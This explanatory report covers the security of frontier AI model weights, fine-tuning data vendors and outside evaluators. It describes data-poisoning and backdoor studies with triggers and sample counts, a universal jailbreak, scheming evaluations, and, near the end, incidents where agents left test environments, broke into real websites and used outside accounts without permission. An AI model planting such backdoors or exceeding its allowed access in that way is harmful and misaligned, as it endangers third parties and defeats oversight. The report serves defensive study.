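Critics objected that Anthropic had lowered its standard just before having to meet it. They also doubted that the change was minor, since nobody outside the company knew what share of its staff could request access. Some suspected that Anthropic would have broken its own policy without the revision. No public evidence supports this, but the timing makes the suspicion reasonable. Anthropic could have reduced it by publishing roughly how many people were in the excluded group.

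Anthropic has a reasonable case for leaving these insiders out of its ASL-3 protections for a model like Claude Opus 4. Those protections mainly address the danger that people with basic technical training will use a model to make chemical, biological or similar weapons. A terrorist group with only that level of training probably can't recruit one of the few people with access to the weights. Anthropic also committed to stronger protections against insiders for models at higher safety levels. The argument gets weaker as models improve, because a rival company or a government has much more to gain from a model that can speed up AI research, and is better able than a terrorist group to bribe someone.

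### The dispute over cloud staff

Anthropic runs its models on other companies' machines, including Amazon's and Google's. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that a developer's weights are at most as secure as its computing providers. (RSP stands for Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's framework for managing severe risks.) Anthropic promised protection against corporate espionage teams, and the post argues that this must include teams at the companies that host its weights. The author thought Anthropic probably couldn't resist such a team, because a provider's executives could give it physical access to the machines.

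The dispute was about whether the provider's staff count as insiders. If they do, those with access to the machines may fall under the exclusion, and Anthropic has not promised to protect its weights against them. If they don't, Anthropic has to protect its weights against people whose badges and accounts another company controls. The author guessed that the broader reading would exclude 2,000–3,000 people, while readers of the policy would have expected 50–100.

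An Anthropic employee replied to the post that "sophisticated insiders" meant people with authorised access to the weights, which thousands of people at the partners did not have. The employee had the impression that Anthropic was highly protected against partner staff who could reach the machines without being authorised to access the weights. But the employee was not responsible for that judgement, didn't know all the details, and couldn't find out why the footnote referred to "systems that process model weights".

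The employee's reading makes sense as a security policy, but the footnote's wording supports the post's author. The practical danger is harder to judge. Even the author put the chance that Amazon, Google or Microsoft would attempt such a theft within a year at only about 6%, and stealing from a customer could cost a cloud company far more than the model was worth. A bribed technician seems a more realistic threat than a plot by executives.

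A clearer policy would avoid the word "insider" and use a table instead. Employees, contractors and cloud staff could each have a row, with columns for permission to read the weights, administrative control of the machines and physical access to them. Anthropic could then state which combinations its protections cover.

### Controlling the cloud operator's access

A developer can't run its cloud provider's offboarding, but it can ask to approve each request by the provider's staff to access the developer's data. Microsoft sells a service for this called Customer Lockbox, and Google Cloud has a similar one called Access Approval. With Customer Lockbox, a support engineer who needs to see a customer's data submits a request, which someone at Microsoft reviews before the customer approves or rejects it. If the customer approves, the engineer gets access for a limited time and the system logs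 it. If the customer doesn't respond, the request expires.

Customer Lockbox works much like two-party control, with the customer as the second party. An AI developer could refuse any request that involves a machine with weights on it, or move the weights elsewhere before Microsoft's engineer starts work. However, Microsoft doesn't have to ask first in some emergencies, such as a major outage, or when it gets a legal demand for data. The service also covers only staff who use the official route, so it wouldn't stop a technician who tampers with a server without filing a request.

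Cloud companies can also design their systems so that staff have no official route to customers' data. Amazon states that its Nitro system gives its staff no way to read data on a customer's virtual machine. The security firm NCC Group reviewed the design and found no gaps that would undermine this claim. The review is good evidence that the design stops administrators who work through software, but weaker evidence that it would stop someone with physical access to the hardware and plenty of time.

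Confidential computing is meant to protect data even while a computer is using it. The weights stay encrypted outside a protected area of the chip. The chip sends the developer's key system a signed statement of which software it is running. If the software matches the approved version, the system releases the key, and the chip decrypts the weights inside the protected area and runs the model. The cloud operator can switch the machine off but, in principle, can't read the weights, no matter how long its staff have access to the machine.

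RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was the right next step for protecting weights, though it wasn't ready for widespread use in 2024. RAND sets three conditions for it. First, the protected area where the model runs must withstand physical attacks, which the versions for AI chips did not do at the time. Second, the key that encrypts the weights must be created in that area and never leave it. Third, the area must run only audited, signed code that can output the model's answers and nothing else.

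Physical attacks can still defeat confidential computing. In 2025 academic researchers published an attack called TEE.fail, which uses a device costing less than $1,000, placed between a server's memory and its processor, to extract secret keys from protected areas on recent Intel and AMD chips. The attacker has to open the machine, which most criminals couldn't do but a data-centre technician could. Data centres that use confidential computing therefore still need guards, cameras and escorts.

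It also moves some of the trust back to the developer. Whoever can approve and sign new code for the protected area could approve a version that sends out the weights. RAND's two-person rule for changes to sensitive code matters as much here as for direct access. At SL4, RAND adds a delay, such as 24 hours, so that others can see and block a proposed change.

### What companies have promised since

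Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. Anthropic (2026) admitted that it might be unable to meet the most demanding safeguards alone, and cited RAND's view that SL5 is "currently not possible". The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic published its detailed security goals in a roadmap, and describes them as public goals rather than hard commitments.

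One of Anthropic's goals is to keep central records of all its critical AI development work and use AI to search them for threats, including "concerning behavior by insiders (both human and AI)". This could detect patterns that a timeout can't, such as an engineer asking for access to the weights every day for 11 weeks. Anthropic also promised risk reports every three to six months, which must address any gap between its own security and its recommendations for the industry.

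The policy had reached version 3.3 by May 2026, and none of the changes that Anthropic lists for versions 3.1 to 3.3 concerns access to weights. In August 2026 the company announced that fewer accounts had standing access to weights. This makes a stolen login less likely to give access to them, but the announcement doesn't show how many people can still request access.

Google DeepMind ties its plans more directly to RAND's levels. Its Frontier Safety Framework, as revised in 2025, recommends security roughly in line with SL2 for models that could substantially help with cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction, and higher levels for models that could greatly accelerate AI research. RAND's SL2 doesn't cover insiders, so that level by itself wouldn't require much protection against a contractor with legitimate access.

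### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to provide adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. Developers can show compliance by following a voluntary code of practice, which Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed. Signatories must set a security goal that names the attackers they intend to stop, including outsiders who don't work for a state and insiders.

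Under the code, signatories keep a register of every device and location that holds unpublished model weights. They authorise only the people and software that need access, require multi-factor authentication, and audit permissions at least every six months. They also limit the number of people who can reach the weights through anything other than a hardened interface, and run background checks on employees and contractors who have access or might reasonably obtain it. A signatory can use different measures if they achieve the same objectives.

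Unlike Anthropic's two-party control, these background checks explicitly cover contractors. The code doesn't limit how long a grant can last or require a second person to approve it, and six months between audits is a long time to leave an unneeded permission open. It is also unclear how narrowly a signatory can define an insider. A company that excluded everyone who can request access to the weights would struggle to argue that it had planned for insider threats, at least for its most dangerous models.

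California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, depends more on disclosure. Large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe how the company secures unreleased weights against unauthorised modification or transfer "by internal or external parties", which covers employees, contractors and cloud staff. The law doesn't specify how strong the protection has to be, so a company could comply by accurately describing weak protection, although customers and journalists could read that description.

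SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. Unauthorised access to weights, or their theft, counts as such an incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. If a contractor copied a complete model and sold it, the developer might not have to report it under this part of the definition until someone was hurt as a result.

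## Fine-tuning pipelines and data vendors

Someone who contributes to fine-tuning can change the model that everybody else uses without having access to its weight files. Even a gig worker who can access only a task page has some of this power, because the developer will train the model on what the worker writes. Stealing a copy of the weights, by contrast, leaves the original model unchanged.

### Where outsiders touch the pipeline

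Outsiders work at four points in a fine-tuning pipeline. At each one they might disclose a secret or tamper with what the model learns.

| Work | What an outsider could disclose | How an outsider could tamper |
|---|---|---|
| Writing and rating examples | What the developer wants the model to learn | Add examples that teach a hidden behaviour |
| Building training environments | Which skills the developer is working on | Reward the wrong behaviour |
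| Running training jobs | Training methods and settings | Swap a dataset or change a setting |
| Handling checkpoints | The complete model | Replace the checkpoint that passed the tests |

A training environment is a simulated task, such as a faulty program for the model to repair, with a grader that scores each attempt. Training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. If the grader checks only that no tests fail, the model can get full marks by deleting the tests. A careless or dishonest environment builder can therefore teach the model to cheat.

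Tampering is the main danger with training environments and with individual labelling workers, who see few instructions but may write hundreds of examples. The labelling firm holds the instructions for every project, so disclosure is probably the bigger danger there. An engineer who runs jobs can do serious harm through tampering or disclosure. The main danger with checkpoints is theft.

Hurel and colleagues rate write access to a model's internals as the riskiest type of access overall because it lets an adversary tamper with the model's behaviour directly. It gets four high ratings in their matrix, and no other type gets more than two. They point out that changes to a model persist for everyone who uses it afterwards, whereas a jailbreak ends with the session. Access to training data gets only a medium rating for manipulation, but a vendor that writes the data has something much closer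 to write access.

### A change that outlasts the account

Suppose a vendor's worker delivers 2,000 examples on day 3. A hundred of them teach the model to answer dangerous requests whenever the prompt contains a certain phrase. The developer trains on the batch on day 20, the worker's account expires on day 30, and the developer releases the model on day 45.

The account expired on schedule, which stopped the worker from adding more examples, but the phrase still works on day 45. The worker can use it through an ordinary customer account, and so can anyone the worker has told. A shorter grant that ended on day 4 wouldn't have helped, because the examples were already in the developer's storage by then.

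The developer had 17 days to check the data before training and another 25 to check the model before release. Whether it could have found the problem depends partly on how many bad examples an attacker needs.

### The 2025 poisoning study

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as an odd phrase. Researchers had generally assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the training data to plant one, which would make larger models harder to poison because they train on more text.

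In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities published a test of that assumption, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). They studied pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch on text that included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger and then gibberish. They also varied the amount of clean text for the two smaller models and ran every setup three times, for a total of 72 models.

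The attack's success depended on the number of poisoned documents and hardly at all on their share of the training data. It failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, making the models produce gibberish after the trigger and normal text without it. The largest model had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training data.

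The study has important limits, because producing gibberish is a simple and not very dangerous behaviour, and frontier models are probably much larger than 13 billion weights. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or for more complex behaviour, such as getting round safeguards. It also argues that the study helps defenders more than attackers, whose main difficulty was already getting their text into the training data. That is a fair point about strangers who post on the web, but it is less reassuring about data vendors, because developers pay them to supply training data.

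### What researchers have shown for fine-tuning

Souly and colleagues also tested fine-tuning, noting that developers often get fine-tuning data from outside contractors, whom an adversary could infiltrate. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless the prompt contained a trigger. The number of poisoned examples again mattered far more than their share, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 examples to 100,000. One model trained on 100 poisoned examples out of 1,000 complied with 96% of harmful requests that included the trigger and none that didn't. In a test on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, 50 to 90 poisoned examples were enough to make the model switch to German on command more than 80% of the time.

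More complicated behaviour seems to take more examples. *SilentCall* (2026) describes 161 training runs on a small model, Qwen3-4B, to plant a backdoor in how an AI agent uses its tools. No run succeeded with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up 49% of the data, and success became common at about 1,000. A thousand is around ten times as many as the German test needed, but a vendor that delivers tens of thousands of examples could still hide them.

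Later training can weaken a backdoor, though the evidence is mixed. Souly and colleagues cut the German backdoor's success rate to below 30% with about 100 examples of German questions answered in English. But they knew which behaviour they wanted to remove, and a developer usually wouldn't. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) reports that backdoors from pretraining survived several stages of clean training in two small models, with 1.7 billion and 4 billion weights. The poison made up 0.1% of the data in that experiment, a far larger share than the 250 documents did.

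Fine-tuning also has several stages, and different vendors may supply the data for each. A model first learns from example answers, and then from preference data, which records which of two answers raters preferred. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (Sanderson, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested poisoning the two stages separately and together. Poison in the example answers had almost no effect once the model had trained on clean preferences. In one pipeline, an attacker who poisoned only the preferences had to reverse 2% of the pairs for the attack to work every time. Reversing 1% was enough for a success rate near 100% if the attacker had also poisoned 0.5% of the refusal examples in the first stage (about 22 examples).

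Clean preference training had therefore suppressed the first backdoor without removing it. A developer that tests each vendor's data separately could find only a negligible problem in each dataset and miss the serious problem they cause together.

### Poison that needs clean data to work

Testing a delivery in isolation can mislead a developer even when there is only one attacker. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) told a model to answer only in German, then had it continue lists of numbers for a user named Michael. They fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on 5,000 of these lists, none of which contained a German word, and the copy never answered in German. When they added 100,000 clean lists written for other users, it answered 72% of ordinary questions in German if the prompt mentioned Michael, and none if it didn't.

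Their explanation is that the name and the number task always appear together in the poisoned lists, so the German habit could go with either, and training tends to attach it to the task. Clean lists contain the task without the name or the habit, so adding them leads the model to attach the habit to the name.

The number lists work only if the attacker generates them with the same base model that the developer later fine-tunes, which limits who could carry out the attack. But Clarke and colleagues found the same pattern without that condition, using a list of archaic bird names that made a model talk as if it were living in the 19th century. The effect on harmful behaviour was weaker. In a test with examples of cheating on tasks, clean data raised the rate of misaligned answers from 6.7% to 15.7%, and only when the model was given the instructions that accompanied the cheating.

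All these experiments used models much smaller than frontier models, and none shows that a vendor's worker has poisoned a commercial model. Even so, they are strong evidence that a few dozen or a few hundred bad examples can matter.

### Controls on the work itself

Since an expired account doesn't remove bad data, the developer also needs controls that follow the data from delivery to release:

- Provenance records show who wrote each example, when, through which account, and which checkpoints trained on it.
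- Quarantine keeps a new delivery in storage that training jobs can't read until the checks are finished.
- Independent review means that somebody who doesn't work for the vendor reads the examples, or a sample of them.
- Signed changes tie an approval to one exact version of the data. If anyone edits the file afterwards, the signature no longer matches and the job won't start.
- Tests before promotion decide whether a checkpoint can move closer to release. Whoever ran the training job shouldn't be able to skip them.
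- Rollback depends on keeping a checkpoint from before the suspect data, along with everything needed to train again without it.

Hurel and colleagues, writing for RUSI's taskforce, list controls for their other categories of risk but none for model manipulation, even though it is one of the reasons write access ranks highest. The closest controls they list are sandboxed fine-tuning and restricted access to the parts of the system that learn from human ratings, both as defences against jailbreaks.

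Reviewing a sample works well for small deliveries and badly for large ones. If *k* of *N* examples are poisoned and a reviewer reads *n* at random, the chance of missing all the poison is about

(1 − *k*/*N*)ⁿ.

If 90 of 10,000 examples are poisoned, a reviewer who reads 300 has a 7% chance of missing them all. If the same 90 are among 100,000 examples, the chance rises to 76%, and the reviewer has to read about 3,000 to bring it back to 7%. The reviewer's work therefore grows with the dataset, while the attacker's stays roughly the same. These figures assume that the reviewer recognises a poisoned example on sight, which would be impossible with Clarke and colleagues' number lists.

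Automatic filters can check every example. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, finds that filtering by quality can remove most poisoned data. But removing most of it may not be enough when an attack's success depends on how many poisoned examples remain. If a filter catches 90% of poisoned examples, an attacker who needs 90 in the training set has to submit 900.

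The developer could also cap how many examples from one person go into a training run. A worker who writes 20 examples a day produces 90, enough for a simple backdoor, in less than a week, well within the life of a 30-day account. A cap of 40 would force the attacker to recruit accomplices or open more accounts. The cap relies on each account belonging to one real person, which the developer can't confirm from provenance records alone.

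Tests of the finished model can miss a backdoor, because a good one stays hidden without its trigger. In the agentic study, the poisoned models matched the clean one on every benchmark and almost never misbehaved on ordinary prompts. The developer can look for phrases or names that turn up unusually often in one vendor's data and try them on the model, though a common name like "Michael" would be easy to overlook. The developer should test each delivery mixed with the clean data it will use, and test the model again after the last stage of training.

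If the developer in the example discovers the problem on day 60, it can use provenance records to identify which checkpoints were trained on the delivery. It can then withdraw the model and retrain from the checkpoint saved before day 20. More training on clean data would be cheaper, but Sanderson and colleagues' results suggest this might only suppress the backdoor.

### Surge AI and Scale AI: documents anyone could open

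The public incidents at data vendors have mostly involved disclosure, and the exposures at Surge AI and Scale AI did not require hacking. In July 2025 Business Insider reported on the open folder that Hurel and colleagues cite as their example of access persistence. The folder held a spreadsheet from the data-labelling firm Surge AI listing the websites gig workers should use or avoid while helping to improve Claude's answers. It was on Google Drive and stayed open until Business Insider flagged it, according to Tom's Guide's *Claude AI training leak reveals trusted and banned websites*. The taskforce's report dates the story to July 2024, but its footnote gives 23 July 2025.

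A week earlier, Inc. had found another of the company's documents open to anyone with the link. *Surge AI Left an Internal AI Safety Doc Public* (2025) describes it as safety guidelines for workers who train chatbots on subjects such as medical advice, violence and hate speech. It had last been updated a year earlier. Guidelines like these could help someone find where a chatbot's rules are vague, although they are much less valuable than a model.

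In June 2025 Business Insider reported a similar problem at Scale AI, a larger labelling company. Scale had kept instructions for projects with Google, Meta and xAI in public Google Docs, some of them marked confidential. Anyone with the link could reportedly read the documents and edit some of them. Scale said it was investigating and had turned off public sharing from the systems it managed.

Edit access to the documents was potentially more harmful than a leak. Someone who changed the instructions could have led hundreds of honest workers to write bad examples, and a cap on each worker's contribution would not have prevented this. There is no public evidence that anyone changed them, but edits to instruction documents need to be signed, just as changes to the data do.

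Account expiry wouldn't have prevented any of these exposures, because a reader with a public link doesn't need an account. An expiry date on the link would have helped, as would regular searches for publicly accessible files.

### Mercor and the LiteLLM compromise

The Mercor breach began with a compromised software library, not with anyone's access to an AI developer. The library, LiteLLM, is free and open source, and lets a program use models from many companies through one interface. In March 2026, attackers used a maintainer's stolen credentials to publish two malicious versions. *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After LiteLLM Supply-Chain Breach*, a summary by the aggregator Particle.news, says they were available for about 40 minutes and names a criminal group called TeamPCP as the likely culprit.

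Mercor confirmed on 1 April that the compromise had affected it. In a statement reproduced in The Record's *Mercor confirms security incident tied to LiteLLM supply chain attack*, it described itself as one of thousands of affected firms. It also brought in outside investigators. *TeamPCP Supply Chain Campaign* (Hartman, 2026), a running report for the SANS Internet Storm Center, listed Mercor as the first victim to come forward officially.

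The amount of data stolen is less certain. A group using the name Lapsus$ claimed to be selling about four terabytes of Mercor's data. Tom's Hardware reports that this allegedly included job candidates' profiles and personal information. Public accounts don't make clear how much of the data concerned customers' training methods, though some of it reportedly helped outsiders guess where Anthropic had put Claude Mythos Preview.

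Meta suspended its work with Mercor after the breach, while OpenAI and Anthropic opened investigations, according to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026), which also reports a class action covering more than 40,000 people. Particle.news' *Meta Halts Work With Mercor After Breach Tied to LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack* relays that OpenAI kept its projects going while it checked whether the breach had exposed its training data. Meta's pause left some workers on its projects unable to log hours, through no fault of their own.

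Meta's pause could keep new secrets from reaching Mercor, but it couldn't recover anything already stolen. Accounts that expired sooner wouldn't have stopped the breach, since Mercor was a current supplier. A rule at Mercor against installing software releases less than a day or two old would probably have kept out a version that was public for 40 minutes. Such a rule also delays urgent security fixes, so it needs exceptions.

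### What the developer cannot switch off

When a developer closes a vendor's account, the vendor still has copies of the instructions, examples and quality scores. The vendor may need some of them to settle a dispute about pay or to train the next group of workers. The developer has to trust the vendor's word that it has deleted the rest.

A developer also can't control who uses a shared login. Suppose it gives a vendor one account for delivering data, and 300 workers share it. The provenance record then shows only the vendor's name. If one worker leaves and still knows the password, the developer has to rely on the vendor to change it, because closing the account would lock out the other 299.

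The developer may not know who is in the supply chain. Wikipedia's article *Surge AI* cites reports from 2023 that the company appeared to own several work platforms under other names, including Data Annotation. The chain also includes the makers of software that vendors use. Mercor's contracts with its customers gave those customers no power over LiteLLM's maintainers.

### Ways to depend less on vendors

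The most thorough remedy is to make vendors work only inside the developer's environment. The developer then controls the documents, logins and logs, and a breach of the vendor exposes far less. This would have prevented much of what happened at Surge AI and Scale AI, provided the developer managed its files better than the vendors did, which isn't guaranteed. Fortune (2026) reported in March that Anthropic had left a store of internal files open to the public, including material on an unreleased model. Workers could still photograph their screens, and a dishonest one could write poisoned examples in the developer's software as easily as in the vendor's, though the developer would at least know which account the examples came from.

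Device checks let people log in only from approved computers. They make stolen passwords less useful and logins harder to share. But gig workers mostly use their own machines, and sending a $700 laptop to each of 10,000 workers would cost $7 million. Device checks make more sense for the few people at a vendor who can download whole datasets or edit the instructions.

An audit can show whether a vendor deletes old data and closes old accounts, but only as of the day of the visit. An audit in January wouldn't have revealed a malicious update in March. Certificates can also be wrong. Tom's Hardware, citing TechCrunch, mentions an allegation that LiteLLM had relied on fake security credentials from the firm Delve. A false certificate can persuade customers to stop checking a vendor's security, though it doesn't itself give an attacker access. A developer would learn more by asking vendors which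 outside software handles its data and how quickly they install updates.

Using fewer vendors makes each one easier to supervise, but a breach or a dishonest employee at one of them can do more damage. Suppose four vendors each hold a quarter of a developer's data and each has a 5% chance of a breach in a year. The developer has about a 19% chance of at least one breach, compared with 5% if a single vendor holds everything. But a breach at the single vendor exposes four times as much data, so the average loss is the same. If a single vendor supplies both the example answers and the preference ratings, one dishonest employee could also have a chance to poison both stages. A developer that wants only two vendors could give each one stage.

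## Evaluation infrastructure and outside testers

A developer loses little by narrowing a labelling worker's access, because the worker can still write good examples from a task page. Tighter limits on an outside tester, such as query caps, filters that stay on and accounts that close early, help protect the model but can keep the tester from finding out what the model can do.

Testing also needs more equipment than it used to. Many earlier evaluations treated the model as a chatbot and prompted it the way a user would, according to OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026). Testing an AI agent takes tools, logins, machines for the agent to work on and sometimes an internet connection, and the tester or the model could misuse any of them.

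### What a limited test can miss

Some dangerous behaviour is rare, so a tester needs many runs to see it. If a model misbehaves in one run out of 1,000, the chance of seeing this at least once in *n* runs is

1 − 0.999ⁿ.

With a cap of 100 runs a day, a tester with five working days gets 500 runs and a 39% chance. With twenty days, the tester gets 2,000 runs and an 86% chance. Raising the cap to 400 runs a day would give the same chance in five days, so a developer in a hurry can partly make up for a short test with a higher cap.

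Repeating a test won't reveal a behaviour that depends on a trigger the tester never types. Charnock and colleagues note that querying alone has proved unreliable for finding jailbreaks and backdoors, and argue that testers who can fine-tune a model or inspect its internals will miss less. They also expect better access to reduce false alarms, since a tester with more time and context can check whether an alarming result was real. Developers have reason to want fewer false alarms too, because one can delay a release.

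If filters stay on during testing, a tester may be unable to tell whether a model can't do something or is being blocked from doing it. In the comments on *Model access for third-parties*, a forum post from summer 2026, a METR employee wrote that always having to work under the safeguards on Anthropic's Claude Fable would be "pretty bad for our ability to measure AI R&D". Another commenter said that Apollo Research had no access to Fable without its strict filters on AI research.

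Part of the case for longer access is that it lets testers draw stronger conclusions. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines four levels of assurance. At the first, auditors largely accept what the company tells them and can't detect deliberate concealment. At the second, they spend months gathering direct evidence and can catch cherry-picked results or a gap between a company's policy and its practice. The paper recommends the first level as a minimum for frontier AI and the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies. It estimates, with very high uncertainty, that an audit would cost $300,000–$600,000 at the first level and $1 million or more at the second.

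Some of the paper's many authors work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which would be among the organisations to get this access. Their interest is a reason to check the argument, but the technical part seems sound. It is less clear how much the results would improve, because more access won't fix a test that measures the wrong thing. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how humans could lose control of AI, told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to generalise results beyond the specific settings of a test.

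### The security case against deeper access

Charnock and colleagues also identify several risks. A malicious evaluator with access to a model that never refuses requests could use it to help carry out a cyberattack. An honest evaluator's notes on how to bypass the safeguards would be valuable to a thief. Evaluators who work for several developers could unintentionally pass know-how from one to another. Developers also have to supervise this work, and few of their staff may have the right experience or the time.

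In August 2026 the evaluator METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its API keys and, in a separate incident, had systematically probed its public-facing systems. The key worked only for public models, and METR believes that neither incident exposed sensitive information. The theft would have been much worse if the key had given access to an unreleased model with its filters off.

Charnock and colleagues conclude that developers can probably manage these risks with technical and legal safeguards. Their conclusion is convincing for the theft of weights, because a tester can study a model's internals without being able to copy the weights. It is less convincing for know-how, which a tester keeps even if their account is closed.

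### Testing time and account length

An evaluator's login could expire at 8 p.m. every day and be renewed each morning for months, as long as the test plan is still in force. A stolen password would then be useless overnight, and the evaluator would lose only a few minutes a day. The method of renewal matters more than the interval. If a person takes an hour to approve each daily renewal, a 20-day test loses 20 of its 160 working hours, but it loses almost none if software checks the date against a signed plan.

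Access that expires every night interrupts tests that run overnight. An agent may need 30 hours for one task, so the test needs its own service account that lasts until the test is due to finish.

Developers also have to be able to restore some access after the test. Charnock and colleagues point out that other researchers can repeat an evaluation only if they can still use the same model. A developer could close every account on the last day, keep the checkpoint, and agree to reopen access if somebody disputes the findings.

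Testers may also have working accounts but receive the right model too late. In April 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in six hours of expert red teaming. OpenAI said it had addressed the problem, but Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reported that the institute couldn't properly test the final configuration. A developer that changes its safeguards in the last week should give testers a few more days with the new version, so that the published results describe the version people will use.

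### How much time testers have had

In 2025, Apollo Research tested OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini for scheming, meaning covert pursuit of goals the developer doesn't want. OpenAI let Apollo see the models' internal reasoning traces at a restricted rate. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) cites this as a precedent for access limited in both time and rate. The rate limit makes it hard to collect enough reasoning to train a copy of the model. It probably has little effect on people who read the traces one by one, but it could seriously slow down software that searches all of them for a rare pattern.

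Placements in 2026 have lasted from six days to four months. The durations below come from METR's posts, including *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), and from Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

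| Reported in 2026 | Testers and host | Subject | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | One METR employee, at Anthropic | Part of the systems that monitor Anthropic's AI agents | Three weeks |
| May | METR, with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI | The risk from AI agents that the companies use internally | Four weeks |
| August | Two METR employees and another researcher, at OpenAI | The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents | Six days on site |
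| October | One METR and one Redwood employee, at OpenAI | The system that monitors OpenAI's agents | Three weeks |
| November | Transluce, at OpenAI | OpenAI's own tests of its models' alignment (whether they behave as intended) | Six weeks |
| November | Six Apollo Research employees, at OpenAI | Whether models try to subvert the company's controls | Four months |

Testers in both three-week placements found previously unknown vulnerabilities, so a fairly short test can be worthwhile when its subject is narrow and the access is deep. The Hugging Face investigation was much harder to fit into the time available. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026. The investigators first had two days on site, and OpenAI later invited them back twice. They had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents. Ryan Greenblatt,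 one of the investigators, said afterwards that these agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

### What the European code and the evaluators' standard ask for

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks signatories to give outside evaluators appropriate access, information and time. It gives a figure only for time, which is at least 20 business days for most risks and methods. Charnock and colleagues describe this figure in one place as what the code considers appropriate and in another as a requirement, so a developer may have some room to argue that it isn't binding. In January 2026 they knew of no company that had given evaluators longer. Apollo's four months at OpenAI amount to more than 80 working days, but they are for a study of the company's development process, not a test before a single release.

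The code has stricter rules about which version of the model evaluators get. For monitoring after release, signatories must give evaluators the version with the fewest safety mitigations, along with its chain of thought. Charnock and colleagues infer that evaluators need the same access before release, because the security risk is about the same. When the risk and the evaluation method require it, evaluators should also get the system prompt, training data and past test results. An evaluator with this much access could easily fall under the code's separate rules for protecting weights, which include background checks, so a signatory has to satisfy both sets of rules.

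The AI Evaluator Forum's standard, AEF-1, sets minimum operating conditions for outside evaluations, including "sufficient technical access to assess the specific system characteristics being evaluated". Depending on the test, this can include system prompts, details of training, the developer's own results and known vulnerabilities. The forum also recommends that evaluators be able to fine-tune a model if its users can, which is sensible because users could train away its safeguards. AEF-1 doesn't provide a list of account permissions for developers to copy, so the developer and evaluator still have to write one for each test.

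### Testing without taking the model away

Several designs give testers deep access while keeping the weights where they are:

- A structured interface runs the test on the developer's machines and returns only the results.
- A locked-down laptop shows the tester a remote screen, with no way to connect a USB drive or a printer.
- A clean room is a sealed computing environment that reaches only the approved models. Gomez and colleagues would disable the clipboard, external drives and screen capture, and log everything the tester does.
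- A secure reading room is a guarded physical space. Testers hand in their phones at the door and can then work freely with the model inside.

Volkov, Schroeder de Witt and Ladish argue for reading rooms and locked-down laptops because they consider query access too shallow for a good audit and handing over weights too risky. They present this as an opinion piece and leave the costs for later work. A tester in London would also have to travel to a reading room in San Francisco or wait for a closer one.

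White-box access, AL3 on Charnock and colleagues' scale, can fit into any of these designs. An evaluator might train a probe, a small program that checks a model's activations for signs of deception. If each piece of text produces 8,192 two-byte numbers in one layer, a million pieces produce about 16 gigabytes. The table of scores might be less than a megabyte. An export limit of 100 megabytes a day would let the evaluator take out the scores but would keep almost all of the activations inside.

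If the developer hosts the test, it may be able to read the questions and train its next model to answer them. Brundage and colleagues therefore want test environments that also keep the developer from watching or influencing the tests. Some systems already hide the questions. Google DeepMind staff have written that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts" in one kind of test, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). Anthropic and UK AISI have tried software that protects both sides' secrets inside a secure area of an Nvidia chip, though only with small models that weren't in commercial use.

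If the developer can't see what the tester asks, however, it can't see misuse either. As a compromise, the developer could log who was connected, when, and how much data moved, while an outside organisation holds the encrypted prompts. That organisation would open them only if the developer and the tester both consented or an agreed alarm went off. This would be slower than ordinary monitoring, so it suits a known team on company hardware better than an unfamiliar tester working remotely.

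### When models under test reached real systems

In summer 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that models had left their test environments and reached real systems on the internet. Tom's Guide reported in October, in *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, that METR was investigating Anthropic's incidents, which came from a misconfigured test environment.

OpenAI described two more cases on 4 August. In the first, Irregular, a firm that tests models for cybersecurity risks, had told OpenAI's models that they had no internet access, but a configuration error gave them access. A made-up target happened to have the same name as a real website, and a model broke into the real site. Irregular found no effects beyond that site's own data, though its audit wasn't finished. OpenAI said related incidents in the same environment had involved other developers, which it didn't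 name.

In the second case, UK AISI had deliberately switched on internet access so that the agents could download tools as a real attacker would. The instructions listed the systems that the agents could attack, but not what they could do on the open internet. The institute counted 19 events in which models went beyond the test. Two involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and the rest another developer's models. In those two, the OpenAI model used outside accounts and services without permission, but OpenAI reported no sign of damage.

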